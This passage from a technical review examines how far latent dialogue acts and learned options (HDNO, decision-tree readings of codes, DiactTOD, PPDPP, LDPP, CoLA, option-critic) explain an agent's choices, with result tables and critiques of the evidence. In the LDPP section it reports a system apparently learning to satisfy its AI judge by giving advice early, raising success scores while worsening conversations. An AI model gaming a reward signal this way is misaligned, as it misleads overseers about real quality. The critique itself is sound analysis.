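HDNO's design does offer an unusually simple way to start asking why it chose an act. In most of these agents, the path from context to latent runs through several layers of a neural network. Here the last step is linear, so the mean is

μ(c) = Wc + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector. Suppose that one entry in the context vector records whether the user has named a day. Changing it from 0 to 1 moves the mean by that entry's column in W, and by the same amount in every conversation. An engineer could check whether this moves the agent away from the yellow group, where it asks for information, and towards the orange one, where it books trains. The user's message also affects the result through its own encoding, which is harder to read. Even so, this would connect the choice to something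 in the conversation, while Wang and colleagues stopped at naming the groups.

An option in HDNO also can't show a plan that extends beyond the current turn, because each option ends with its sentence and the agent then chooses again from the new context. In the taxi conversation, HDNO asks when the user wants to leave, then where the user is going, and then books the taxi. LaRL, given the same conversation, announces a booking in its first response, before the user has given a destination. When HDNO asks its second question, the record of the user's wishes still has no destination. That is enough to explain the question without a plan to collect the details and then book.

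Reward training favours acts that tend to lead to higher reward later in the conversation, but that is different from following a plan that an engineer could read in the log. If an option called "collect the booking details" ran for several turns and stopped when the details were complete, the engineer could use it to predict what the agent would do next. HDNO's "ask for more information" describes only the sentence that the user is about to see.

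In one part of their evaluation, Wang and colleagues asked 30 people to rate responses for 31 randomly selected turns from 1 to 5 for fluency and for appropriateness to the context. HDNO scored highest on both, with an especially large lead over LaRL on appropriateness. This is good evidence that people liked the responses, but Wang and colleagues did not ask them about the latent acts. They could have given the participants the names of the eight groups and some new responses, and asked whether the names fitted. They could also have compared how well participants predicted HDNO's responses from the context alone and from the context plus a name.

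## Reading a system's acts from its codes with a decision tree

Wang and colleagues named each group of HDNO's latent vectors based on three sentences and never measured how often the names were right. Hudeček and Dušek (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision*, measured this for their own system. They trained a simple classifier to predict a response's dialogue act from its code alone, and compared the predictions with known acts. They also built the system with and without a bypass, so their results show how a bypass affects the codes.

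The system is meant for a call centre that keeps transcripts of its calls and a log of its clerks' database queries, but can't afford to label the conversations. The system learns from those two records by imitating the clerks, without reinforcement learning.

### How the system produces a turn

The design extends the variational recurrent network, which Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data*, developed for speech and handwriting. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state h. The variational kind adds a latent variable at every step. Here, each step is one turn of the conversation:

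1. An encoder turns the user's message, u, into a vector.
2. The high-level policy computes the probabilities of the codes from that vector and the hidden state, p(z|h,u).
3. The generator writes the response, x, from the code.
4. The recurrent network updates h using the user's message and the code.

During training, a recognition network also reads the human clerk's response and assigns it a code. For the system's side of the conversation, training maximises

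E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x,h,u) ‖ p(z|h,u))

A separate term makes the encoder keep enough of the user's message to rebuild it. The penalty compares the recognition network's codes with the policy's prediction instead of a fixed prior, so a code the policy can already predict from the conversation is not penalized. In live use, the system takes the most probable value of each variable from the policy. By default it has ten variables with 20 values each, which gives the same 10 trillion combinations as LaRL.

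*A Survey on Dialog Management* (2020) describes an earlier model of this type that used one code for a whole round of dialogue. Such a code might stand for "the user asks for a phone number and the clerk gives it". This doesn't usefully explain what the system decided, because the system doesn't choose what the user says. Hudeček and Dušek therefore used an ordinary encoder for the user's messages and codes only for the system's responses. The split also lets the model learn different behaviour for users, who mostly ask questions, and clerks, who mostly answer them.

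Database queries and their results appear as extra turns in the dialogue. In one example, a user asks for a moderately priced Italian restaurant, and the system responds with "query italian moderate". The next turn contains the details of a restaurant called Pizza Express instead of a user message, and the system has to use them to make an offer.

### Predicting the act from the code

A decision tree classifies things through a series of yes-or-no checks. Here, each check tests whether one variable of the code has a particular value, such as 8 for z_4, and each branch ends in the name of an act.

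The tree learns its checks from codes whose acts are already known. At each point it picks the check that leaves the purest groups, meaning those with the lowest Gini index. A group's index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each act. For example, a group of five offers and five goodbyes has an index of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a check splits it into a group of four offers and one goodbye and a group of one offer and four goodbyes, each new group has an index of 0.32.

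MultiWOZ already has act labels, but for CamRest676, a set of 676 conversations about restaurants, Hudeček and Dušek wrote rules that assign acts such as offering a place or giving details. For comparison, they gave the same kind of tree the internal representations of three other models: GPT-2, a pretrained language model; HRED, an earlier recurrent dialogue model; and VHRED, a variant of HRED with continuous latents.

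| What the tree had to go on | Acts in CamRest676 | Acts in MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| The system's codes | 75.3% | 69.1% |
| GPT-2's representations | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| HRED's representations | 64.5% | 43.7% |
| VHRED's representations | 52.1% | 32.3% |
| Nothing (always the most common act) | 41.7% | 31.6% |

These are good results for codes that the system learned without act labels, and they are far better evidence of meaning than HDNO's 24 sentences. The comparison with GPT-2 shows that the codes are easier to read, which is what matters for explanation, but not that they contain more information about the act. A tree checks one number at a time, which suits a code made of separate categories, while a language model usually spreads information over many numbers. GPT-2's representations may therefore contain just as much about the act in a form that a tree can't easily use.

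Training the tree also requires act labels, which the call centre's system does not need. An engineer who wants to read the system's codes this way has to label some responses or write rules to label them.

### One path through a small tree

Hudeček and Dušek print a decision tree for CamRest676 that they limited to a depth of four. It has seven checks and eight leaves, and it is right 73% of the time. That is 2.3 points below the full tree, a difference that could easily be due to chance with a test set of about 68 conversations.

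Suppose a code has z_4 = 3, z_5 = 2 and z_6 = 6. (The order of the checks is made up for illustration, but the checks and the act are from the printed tree.) The tree first checks whether z_4 is 8. It isn't, so the code goes left, to a check of whether z_6 is 6. It is, so the code goes right, to a check of whether z_5 is 7. It isn't, so the code goes left again and reaches the act "no match". The engineer can read the code as a decision to tell the user that no restaurant fits.

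This gives an engineer a quick and reliable way to look up the act, and anyone can follow it. But two of the three steps only check that a variable doesn't have a certain value, and knowing that a variable with 20 possible values isn't 8 still leaves 19 possibilities. The tree also doesn't give each value a meaning of its own, since z_6 = 6 can lead to a different act when the other variables change. Half of the eight endings are "offer place", so several quite different descriptions lead to the same act.

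### Homogeneity and an expert's labels

The tree can split on whichever variables help predict the act. Hudeček and Dušek also tested whole codes by grouping the responses that share one and computing homogeneity, the share of uncertainty about the act that the code removes. They compared the codes with k-means groups of sentence embeddings, vectors from a pretrained network that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

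| Labels | The system's codes | Grouped sentence embeddings | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in CamRest676 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Acts in MultiWOZ | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Domains in MultiWOZ | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The random scores are useful, and the LAED study lacked them. On CamRest676, even random groups score 0.20, so the codes' 0.65 is less impressive than it would be on MultiWOZ, though still well above chance. On MultiWOZ acts, the codes do about as well as the sentence embeddings, so the system is not needed just to sort responses by act. The codes are still more useful for explanation, because the system generates its response from the code and does not use the embedding groups.

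For the remaining test, an expert looked at whole codes from the validation data, together with sample utterances, and assigned an act to each code. These labels were correct for 58.7% of the test responses on CamRest676, compared with 41.7% for always guessing the most common act and 75.3% for the tree. The expert was at a real disadvantage because there were so many possible combinations and only complete codes could be labelled, whereas the tree could ignore variables unrelated to the act. Only one expert did the labelling, and no one else checked the names, whereas crowd workers checked them for LAED.

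### What happens when the generator sees the user's words

In the usual variational recurrent network, the generator receives both the hidden state and the latent. *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech* (2022) points out that such a network can learn to ignore part or all of the latent. In the dialogue system's equations, the basic generator receives only the code, as in LaRL.

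Hudeček and Dušek also built a version with attention. Before producing each word, its generator weights every word of the user's message and takes the weighted average of their vectors as an extra input. This opens a bypass from the context to the response. The two versions are otherwise much the same, so comparing them comes close to isolating the bypass's effect.

| Data | Generator | Mutual information between code and response | Responses with the right entity | Acts the tree predicted correctly |
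|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamRest676 | Code only | 0.34 | 24% | 75.3% |
| CamRest676 | Code and attention | 0.22 | 81% | 61.6% |
| MultiWOZ | Code only | 0.27 | 5% | 69.1% |
| MultiWOZ | Code and attention | 0.05 | 8% | 66.4% |

The entity column counts only responses that mention an entity, such as a restaurant. Mutual information also fell on a third dataset of conversations in cars, from 0.47 to 0.11. With attention, the generator needs less information from the code.

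Attention helps because the restaurant's name arrives in the place of a user's message, where attention can pick it out. Without attention, the code has to carry the name along with everything else. On CamRest676, the bypass more than tripled the share of correct entities, and most operators would accept a less informative code for that gain. On MultiWOZ, it reduced the mutual information by about four-fifths and gained three percentage points.

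In the MultiWOZ rows, mutual information between the code and the words collapsed, yet the tree's accuracy fell by less than three points. An engineer who looked only at the tree would have thought the two versions almost equally well explained and missed how much weaker the code's connection to the words had become.

It is hard to say how weak the connection became. Predicting 66.4% of acts correctly, when a blind guess gets 31.6%, requires at least 0.37 bits of information about the act, so the code must contain more than the published figure of 0.05. That figure may be an average over the ten variables, or the codes may predict the human clerk's act well while the system's own responses follow them poorly.

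Filling in names after generation is a simpler way to get them right than opening a bypass. LaRL's generator wrote placeholders, and a later step replaced them with names and numbers, so its codes didn't have to hold those details. Hudeček and Dušek suggest this method as an alternative to attention, along with letting the generator copy words from the context.

### The act is not the reason for it

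The decision tree translates a code that the policy has already chosen into the name of an act. If an engineer asks why the system reported no match, the tree shows only that z_6 was 6. The policy set z_6 to 6 because of something in the conversation, which isn't part of the tree's input. Hudeček and Dušek's tests therefore don't support their conclusion that "the reason for choosing an action can be described in an explainable way".

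To explain the choice, the engineer would need a second tree that predicts the code or the act from facts about the conversation, such as whether the database returned anything or whether the user has named a cuisine. If the system chose "no match" after almost every empty result and rarely otherwise, the engineer could give the empty result as the reason. *Latent-IM* (2026) makes a similar distinction for large language models that handle speech, separating when the model should make a conversational move, such as asking for clarification, from how it carries out the move.

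The tree appears to predict the acts in the human clerk's responses, so a correct prediction doesn't guarantee that the system's own response performs the act. One could test this by changing z_4 to 8, following the tree to the act it now predicts, and checking whether the system's response changes to match. The test is easy to set up because the tree already gives the expected result of each change.

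The system with these readable codes performed poorly. With the code-only generator, it completed 28% of dialogues on CamRest676 and 10% on MultiWOZ, by an approximate measure that checks the user's requirements only when the system queries the database. In the example about the Italian restaurant, the version with attention correctly made an offer but offered a Pizza Hut instead of Pizza Express. A code that means "offer a place" would explain either response equally well.

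For comparison, Hudeček and Dušek list a supervised system at 85% on MultiWOZ and 73% on CamRest676, but these figures seem to be mixed up. Their source, *SOLOIST* (2020), reports 72.9% success and an Inform score of 85.5% on MultiWOZ, and 87.1% success on CamRest676. The gap to the supervised system is large with either set of figures.

### Acts made of words

To spare people from having to translate codes, a system could choose words instead. Huang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable and Explainable Dialogue Generation via Explicit Action Learning*, summarised each system utterance in a few words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, three differently worded questions about where the user is leaving from all become "request, departure".

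The words come from a memory in which each entry is one word. The system encodes an utterance, compares it with every entry and picks a word. It then updates the encoding with what it found and either picks another word or stops. A separate network keeps a record of what the user wants, and training favours words that have the same effect on this network as the full utterance. People must label the record at every turn, which is much more supervision than a log of database queries provides. Training also includes recovering the record from the memory, which discourages the system from copying most of the utterance.

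A planner then learns to choose a summary based on the conversation, and a generator turns that summary into a response. As in LaRL, reward adjusts only the planner. The system reached 77.1% success on MultiWOZ, compared with 76.2% for MALA, the group's earlier system with unnamed codes. With a fifth of the training data, its lead was larger, at 61.8% against 56.2%.

Readable summaries let an engineer tell a bad decision from bad wording. In one example, a user wants to leave from King's Lynn after 10:00. The planner chooses "inform, leaveat, request, departure", and the response asks where the user would like to depart from. The planner made the mistake, because the user had already given the departure point. In another, a user asks for Italian food in the centre. The planner chooses "inform, food, area", but the response asks whether the user has a preference about the area. This plan was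 reasonable, but the generator didn't follow it, which was possible because the generator also receives the conversation as input.

Summaries in words can mislead readers more easily than numbered codes, because a reader will naturally believe a word but would check what code 7 means before interpreting it. For example, one utterance in the training data gives an address and a price, but its summary contains "area" instead of "address". Huang and colleagues give only a few examples of such errors, don't report how common they are, and didn't study whether the summaries help people.

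### Acts taken from labels

Wu, Gung and colleagues (2023), in *DiactTOD*, went back to labelled acts but kept a latent space. A pretrained sentence encoder turns each label into a vector, so labels with similar meanings from different datasets end up close together. The policy predicts a vector, ẑ, from the conversation, and the system replaces it with the nearest one in a table of valid acts:

z′ = argmin_{z∈S} ‖z − ẑ‖

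where S is the table. Every vector that reaches the generator therefore has a name from the start, and nobody has to cluster anything or train a tree.

Engineers can also control the system by deleting entries from the table. If an engineer removes every act that doesn't request a certain detail, the policy's choice moves to the nearest act that does. The system, which had not been trained on MultiWOZ, had a success rate of 71.4% with such rules and 55.4% without them. The network was the same in both cases, so the choice of act affects the network's output, even though the generator also receives the conversation as input.

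The rules also supply some of the reasons that the decision tree can't. When a rule has removed the alternatives, the engineer knows why the system asked for the detail, because a person wrote the reason down. But Wu and colleagues wrote their rules to suit the Inform and Success scores. They acknowledge that handwritten rules may not work for more complicated tasks, and suggest reinforcement learning for those. Their method also depends on a predefined list of acts. *CoDial* (2025) takes handwritten rules further by turning a written plan of the whole dialogue into program code for a language model to follow.

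Language models have since made it much easier to name learned acts. King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, started from unlabelled conversations, a description of the available database functions and a list of possible acts. A language model proposes several acts for each human response, and the system keeps the one that makes the response most probable. It then trains on these guesses and uses the improved model to label the conversations again. The finished system chooses acts such as Offer(hotel_name='acorn guest house') before it writes, and reached 68.3% success on MultiWOZ.

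A response can depart from its act even when every act has a name. King and Flanigan examined ten conversations in which at least one of two versions of their system had failed. The version that took the language model's first guess at each label wrote a response unfaithful to its act in six of them, and the version that compared several guesses did so in one. Because these conversations were chosen for their failures, we can't use them to estimate how often unfaithful responses occur overall. But counting such responses directly checks whether the stated act matches what the system said, and neither a tree's accuracy nor a homogeneity score can replace that check.

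## Latent strategies that steer a large language model

Acts such as offering a hotel are easy to list in advance, but the moves that comfort an unhappy person or persuade someone to give to charity are harder to list. In such conversations, large language models also tend to go along with the user instead of leading the user towards a goal. Some researchers therefore add a small planner that chooses a strategy for each turn, and the language model writes the reply.

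### Strategies from a list

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces PPDPP, a planner that picks from strategies named by experts. It has eight strategies for emotional support, 11 for haggling over a price and five for tutoring. Each strategy has a matching English instruction that goes into the language model's prompt.

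The planner first learns from conversations in which people have labelled the strategies. It then learns from rewards in conversations where one language model plays the helper, another plays the user, and a third judges whether the goal has been reached. The planner receives a small penalty for each turn that ends without reaching the goal.

Training on reward changes only the planner, as in LaRL. The strategy "Providing suggestions" therefore leads to the same instruction before and after training, and an engineer can read that instruction without having to name any codes. But the language model also reads the conversation, so it may not follow the instruction.

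### Learning strategies from recorded conversations

He, Liao and colleagues (2024) objected in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* that such lists take a lot of expert work, may be incomplete and are too coarse. Their system, LDPP, learns its strategies from unlabelled conversations in three stages.

The first stage discovers the strategies. An encoder reads a recorded reply, u, and gives a weight to each of K vectors in a learned table, the codebook. The strategy is the weighted sum of these vectors:

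z = Σ_k p_k(u) · Z_k

where Z_k is the kth entry and the weights p_k(u) add up to 1. A generator then tries to rebuild the reply from the strategy and the conversation so far, and training adjusts the encoder, the codebook and part of the generator to make the recorded reply more probable.

As in LAED, the encoder doesn't see the conversation, but the generator does, even while the strategies are being learned. One strategy can therefore cover two unrelated kinds of reply, which LAED's design discouraged.

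In the second stage, a planner learns to predict the strategy from the conversation alone, by matching the weights that the encoder gave to the recorded reply. ChatGPT has already scored every recorded turn from −1 to 1, and the planner learns only from turns that score above a threshold. The threshold is 0.1 for emotional support and −1.1 for persuasion, so the filter removes no persuasion turns.

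This stage also trains two networks that estimate future reward. Q(h,z) estimates it for using strategy z after conversation h, and V(h) estimates it for the conversation whatever the strategy. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(h,z) = Q(h,z) − V(h)

The third stage is offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded conversations without holding new ones. The model again learns to imitate the recorded turns, but turns with a higher advantage, A, get more weight. The planner learns to raise the probability of the recorded reply's strategy with weight e^(τA), where τ sets how strongly the advantage matters. The generator learns to raise the probability of each token in the reply with weight e^A. In the generator's training, a turn with an advantage of 0.5 therefore gets a weight of about 1.65, and one with −0.5 gets about 0.61.

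The generator keeps learning during this stage, which in HDNO could change what a latent vector meant. That meaning can change less in LDPP, because the generator still learns to produce the recorded replies from the strategies assigned to them after the first stage. The advantage changes only how much weight each pair of strategy and reply gets in training.

The advantage estimates how much better a strategy is than usual at that point in the conversation. An engineer could use it to explain why training favoured a strategy. But the planner doesn't compare advantages when it chooses a strategy in live use, because LDPP then runs without the networks that compute them.

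### How a frozen language model receives a strategy

A language model normally receives text, which it turns into one vector per token. LDPP's strategy is instead a vector that corresponds to no word. The language model is frozen and can't learn to interpret this vector, so He and colleagues put a trainable adapter, the P-Former, between the strategy and the model.

The adapter passes a few learned vectors through several transformer layers, each of which mixes in information from the strategy. The language model can take the resulting vectors in place of tokens. For emotional support, the prompt asks the model to reply in one short sentence "using the following dialogue strategy", followed by the adapter's vectors. An engineer reading LDPP's prompt would find a list of numbers where PPDPP would have an English instruction.

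The language model also reads the conversation, so it can reply without relying on the strategy, and the adapter could learn to produce nearly the same vectors for every strategy. Such an adapter might still improve the replies by acting as a fixed extra instruction, for example to offer advice quickly. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that the choice of strategy matters.

### Why a mixture seldom has one name

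He and colleagues used a weighted sum so that a reply could combine several strategies. This is sensible, because a supportive reply often both comforts the user and makes a suggestion. The weighted sum also lets a small codebook express many strategies, but it makes the log much harder to read.

Suppose the codebook has three entries, each with two coordinates, and somebody has reliably named them:

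| Entry | Coordinates | Weight in this turn |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting | (0, 0) | 0.45 |
| Suggesting | (4, 0) | 0.45 |
| Asking a question | (2, 1) | 0.10 |

The generator receives

0.45·(0, 0) + 0.45·(4, 0) + 0.10·(2, 1) = (2.0, 0.1)

Comforting and suggesting tie for the highest weight, so there is no single top entry to report. The engineer could name the nearest entry instead, but that would be "asking a question", which contributed least. It is at a distance of 0.9, while the other two are each 2.0 away.

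This mismatch is less likely in a real codebook with many coordinates. If the entries have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions, the nearest entry is always the one with the highest weight, but training does not guarantee that arrangement.

The engineer could report all the weights, such as "45% comforting, 45% suggesting and 10% asking". This would accurately describe the adapter's input, but the adapter is a neural network, so an equal mix of two strategies may not produce a reply that does half of each. A list of 24 weights could also be too long to be useful.

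This problem is minor if one entry usually has a weight of about 0.98, because each strategy is then effectively a single code, but naming one entry is misleading if the weights are usually spread over five or six. He and colleagues don't report the weights, but they attribute LDPP's good results with only six entries to its ability to combine them, which suggests that mixtures matter.

### What the success rates measure

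He and colleagues tested LDPP by having one language model play the helper and another play the user. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, a model from 2023) judged the conversation after each turn. For emotional support, it voted ten times after each turn, choosing between "worse" (−1), "same" (−0.5), "better" (0.1) and "solved" (1). A conversation succeeded if the average exceeded 0.6 within ten turns, which requires at least six of the ten votes to be "solved".

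The table gives success rates on ExTES and ESConv, two sets of emotional support conversations, and on P4G, in which one person persuades another to donate to Save the Children. All the systems except ChatGPT used the same language model, Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters. For ESConv, LDPP used the planner trained on ExTES.

| System | ExTES | ESConv | P4G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no strategy | 0.613 | 0.623 | 0.630 |
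| ChatGPT, no strategy | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.460 |
| PPDPP, named strategies | 0.558 | 0.515 | 0.745 |
| LDPP before the third stage | 0.623 | 0.538 | 0.570 |
| LDPP | 0.903 | 0.781 | 0.795 |

LDPP also scored higher than these systems with a later version of GPT-3.5 as the judge. On ExTES, it scored 0.860, compared with 0.675 for ChatGPT and 0.540 for PPDPP.

Before the third stage, the learned strategies barely helped on ExTES and lowered success on the other two datasets, compared with using no strategy. Training with reward then produced a large gain. But as in HDNO, both parts learn at this stage, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from choosing better strategies. He and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the trained adapter and giving it a fixed or random strategy.

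The choice of judge is another problem. ChatGPT also supplied the training rewards, so LDPP may have learned what ChatGPT labels as a solved problem. The judge's instructions are to choose "solved" if the patient has realised how to solve the problem, which favours a helper who gives advice. He and colleagues noticed that LDPP tends to offer suggestions soon after the user describes the problem, without asking for details. They acknowledge that this could raise the success rate while making the conversation worse.

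The human evaluation of LDPP supports this concern. Three people compared 50 emotional support conversations from each system. They preferred LDPP to PPDPP overall in 68% of cases and preferred PPDPP in 10%. Against the same language model fine-tuned on the recorded conversations without strategies, LDPP won overall by 26% to 18% but lost by 6% to 32% on exploring and identifying the user's problem. An engineer could learn from the strategy's name that LDPP gave advice, but not why it did so early. A likely reason is that ChatGPT rewarded the advice.

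### What the strategies were shown to mean

The evidence about meaning is a plot and sample sentences. He and colleagues assigned each recorded reply to the nearest codebook entry, took the 500 replies closest to each entry, and plotted the most used entries in two dimensions. They observe that replies in the same group are similar in meaning. But keeping only the closest replies makes the groups look tidier than they are, because it leaves out mixtures that lie between entries.

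They also print three representative replies for each of the six most common entries on ExTES. They don't name the strategies, so the table only summarises the samples.

| Entry | What the three replies do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Greet the user, mostly asking how they are |
| 14 | Sympathise, and ask for an example of a recent argument or misunderstanding |
| 15 | Reassure a user who is frustrated by a conflict |
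| 17 | Present dealing with a misunderstanding as a positive step |
| 19 | Sympathise with a user who feels discouraged or overwhelmed |
| 20 | Encourage the user to keep building new relationships |

Most of these would be easy to name, and some are more specific than the usual expert categories. They also mix what a reply does with its topic. Entries 15 and 19 both acknowledge the user's feelings, and the clearest difference in the samples is that entry 15 concerns conflicts. If that difference holds beyond the samples, the planner's choice between them partly reflects the user's problem rather than a decision about how to help.

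For persuasion, the four most common entries are used to describe the charity's work, ask whether the user has heard of it, greet the user and thank them. He and colleagues extended the persuasion dataset by having ChatGPT complete the openings of human conversations, so the strategies may partly reflect how ChatGPT tends to write.

The 18 chosen sentences are weaker evidence than the 24 random ones for HDNO. He and colleagues report no homogeneity score, although ESConv's eight types of support strategy could have served as labels. They also ran no naming study and didn't swap one strategy for another in the same conversation to see whether the reply changed. In their conclusion, they leave the explainability of the strategies to future work, so LDPP's success rates shouldn't count as evidence that its strategies explain anything.

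### Are named strategies worth a lower score?

The gap between LDPP's 0.903 and PPDPP's 0.558 can't be attributed to named strategies alone, because the two methods differ in other ways. On ExTES, PPDPP did worse than the same language model with no strategy. He and colleagues attribute the poor results of several other prompt-based methods to the small model's difficulty following instructions, which may also have held PPDPP back. LDPP has an adapter trained to make the model follow its strategies. A fairer comparison would give the named strategies an adapter and the same training on recorded conversations.

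An operator can also remove a named strategy from the list, as with DiactTOD's table of acts. One such strategy is self-disclosure, in which the helper talks about their own experiences. Deleting an entry from LDPP's codebook is a less reliable way to block a strategy, because a mixture of the remaining entries may be close to the deleted one.

Learned strategies have an advantage when nobody knows which categories matter. If entry 17 means presenting a difficult conversation as a positive step, it is more informative to an engineer than "affirmation and reassurance". People could check whether that name fits new replies, as they did for LAED, and then add it to the list of named strategies. Until then, an engineer who needs to explain individual replies is better off with PPDPP's coarser names, even though a reply may not follow the named strategy.

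### CoLA: a code for every token

*Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds latent choices into the language model itself. Its system, CoLA, adds 64 codes to Llama-3.1-8B and chooses one before every token.

During training, one network reads the text so far and the next token, and assigns a code to that step. The modified language model learns to predict the token from the text and the code, and a policy learns to predict the code from the text alone. To generate text, the policy samples a code and the language model outputs the most probable token for it. Only the choice of code is random, so a given text has at most 64 possible next tokens.

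There is good evidence that the language model uses the latent codes. With the codes assigned in training, its average prediction loss was 0.45, compared with 1.77 for the original Llama. This corresponds to reducing the number of plausible next tokens from about six to fewer than two. The loss is this low only because a network that had seen the answer chose the codes, but the language model could not have benefited from that information if it had ignored the codes.

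Relying on such codes can also hurt performance. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on mathematics using codes produced with access to the next token, it solved 25.0% of the problems in a test set. It solved 41.0% when they used codes from the policy, which does not have access to that token. LaRL had a similar mismatch between the codes available in training and those available in conversation.

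There is much less evidence that the codes are meaningful. Jia and colleagues show word clouds of the words produced under four of the 64 codes. One code produces many programming terms, such as "java" and "python". Another produces words about time and some names of people and places. The third produces words including "long" and "major", and the fourth produces words including "give", "offering" and "guidance". They describe this as "a degree of interpretability", but they didn't ask anyone to name the codes or test such names on new text.

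Even a perfect name for a code would explain little about a whole response, as with the per-token codes of Li and colleagues. The network that assigns codes also takes the preceding text as input, so a code's meaning can change with the context.

In one experiment, Jia and colleagues drew the codes at random. The model's texts then differed from each other in meaning more than the original Llama's did, as measured by a separate network. Changing the codes therefore changes the text, but this doesn't show that each code has the effect its word cloud suggests.

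Training on a reward changes only CoLA's policy, which helped keep its answers sensible. Jia and colleagues trained both CoLA and a token-level model on an imperfect reward for an academic style, without a penalty for straying from their earlier behaviour. When told to find the longest river in Africa, the token-level model replied with a request to clarify what that phrase meant, while CoLA named the Nile. Li and colleagues later adapted CoLA to conversations about images. Because images paired with text are scarce, they also used large amounts of plain text to learn the codes.

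### Latent actions that stand for stock phrases

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, used new vocabulary symbols as latent actions. Each symbol replaces a phrase of two to six words that an agent uses repeatedly. An engineer can look up the phrase in a table, so nobody has to guess what a symbol represents.

The method searches the agent's past runs for phrases that are frequent and have a predictable next word. It ranks them by

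frequency / (H + 1)

where H is the entropy of the next word in bits. A phrase that occurs 3,000 times with an entropy of 2 scores 1,000, and one that is equally frequent but has an entropy of 5 scores 500. The model then learns to make the same predictions after reading a symbol as the original model makes after reading the full phrase.

Huang and colleagues want the symbols to cover stock text, such as the format of a call to a search tool, and leave the search query in ordinary words. The agent then takes less compute to run, but the symbols leave out the decisions most in need of explanation. If an agent searches for "Next British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour", the symbol shows only that it is searching, and a reader has to learn what it is looking for from the words.

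The filter meant to protect such content excludes only phrases with an entropy above 10 bits. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times can't reach that level, even if a different word follows it every time. For programming tasks, the method accepts phrases that occur as few as ten times, so the filter can't exclude those that occur 1,000 times or fewer. The ranking still favours predictable phrases, and only about 100 phrases become symbols.

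Huang and colleagues replaced more and more of the agent's text with symbols. Performance on trivia questions and web tasks improved at first, then fell sharply once the symbols began to replace queries and names. This supports their view that a symbol works only while the phrases it replaces serve the same function wherever they appear.

To test whether the symbols help only by shortening the text, they also added meaningless padding to restore its original length. They report that the agent still beat an ordinary one in every setting, but their figures don't quite support this. With the Qwen model, padding removed the whole gain on programming tasks, where both agents scored 53.64%. It also removed nearly all of the gain on web tasks, where the score fell from 39.84% to 34.40%, compared with 34.15% for the ordinary agent. The gain on trivia questions remained. Each result comes from a single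 run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Neither test swaps one symbol for another to check that the agent's behaviour changes as the two phrases would suggest. In a further experiment, the symbols replaced parts of the fixed instructions that an agent reads before it starts. Replacing 6.7% of those instructions raised accuracy on trivia questions from 42.2% to 53.6%, but the agent hadn't chosen those symbols, so they can't explain its decisions.

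## Options learned in control tasks and inside a sequence model

A code that lasts for one token is little help in predicting what a system will do next, and HDNO's options end with each sentence. In games and robot control, an option can run for dozens of steps, so an engineer could use a correct name for it to predict what the agent is about to do. The name is also easier to check, because researchers often build the task themselves and know its subgoals.

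### How the option-critic learns its options

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) gave the standard method for learning options from reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. Training adjusts how each option acts, when it stops and how the agent chooses between options to increase the expected reward. Any option can start in any state, so an engineer can't learn anything from where an option is allowed to start.

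Part of the agent, called the critic, estimates three values:

- Q(s,o,a), the future reward from taking action a in state s while following option o
- Q(s,o), the future reward from following option o in state s
- V(s), the future reward from choosing an option afresh in state s

When an action takes the agent from s to s′, training changes the option's policy, π_o, in proportion to

∇ log π_o(a|s) · Q(s,o,a)

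and its probability of stopping, β_o, in proportion to

−∇β_o(s′) · (Q(s′,o) − V(s′))

The rule for the policy makes actions more probable if they lead to more reward, much as REINFORCE does. The rule for stopping compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of switching. If continuing at a doorway is worth 0.6 and choosing again is worth 0.8, the difference is −0.2, so training makes the option more likely to stop there. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that the same rule makes an option last longer when it is worth more than a newly selected one.

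Bacon and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. With four or eight options, the agent was more likely to stop an option near a doorway, although nobody had specified doorways as useful places to reach. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, an agent with two options used one for action sequences that included moving up and the other for sequences that included moving down.

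These options look sensible, but the evidence is a map of stopping probabilities and a typical stretch of play. "Up" also explains little about what a submarine is doing, because it doesn't distinguish between surfacing for oxygen and lining up a shot at a shark.

### Why reward alone can lose the options

An agent that chooses a single action at each step can play these games optimally, so keeping an option running earns it no extra reward. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained only for reward will tend to disappear in the long run.

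The stopping rule speeds this up. If V(s′) is the value of the best option in state s′, then Q(s′,o) − V(s′) is never positive, so training can make an option more likely to stop but never less likely. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that without a countermeasure, the stopping probability in Atari games quickly rose to 100%. Every option then lasted a single step, so the log of options was no shorter than the log of joystick movements.

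*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes two other ways for options to collapse. One option may learn the whole task and take over, or several options may become very similar. The stopping rule contributes to the takeover because it quickly ends an option that looks worse than another, before the agent has explored what the option could do. If an agent always uses option 2, knowing that it chose option 2 doesn't explain any of its decisions.

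### Extra options as extra attempts

In the four-room task, agents with more options reach the goal faster. To test whether the options had captured useful stages of the journey, Liu and Jing (2026, *When Do Options Help?*) forced every option to stop after one step. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal after training, in a version of the task where every step is penalized.

| Number of options | Learned stopping | Stopping after every step | Stopping after every step, with exploration inside options |
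|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

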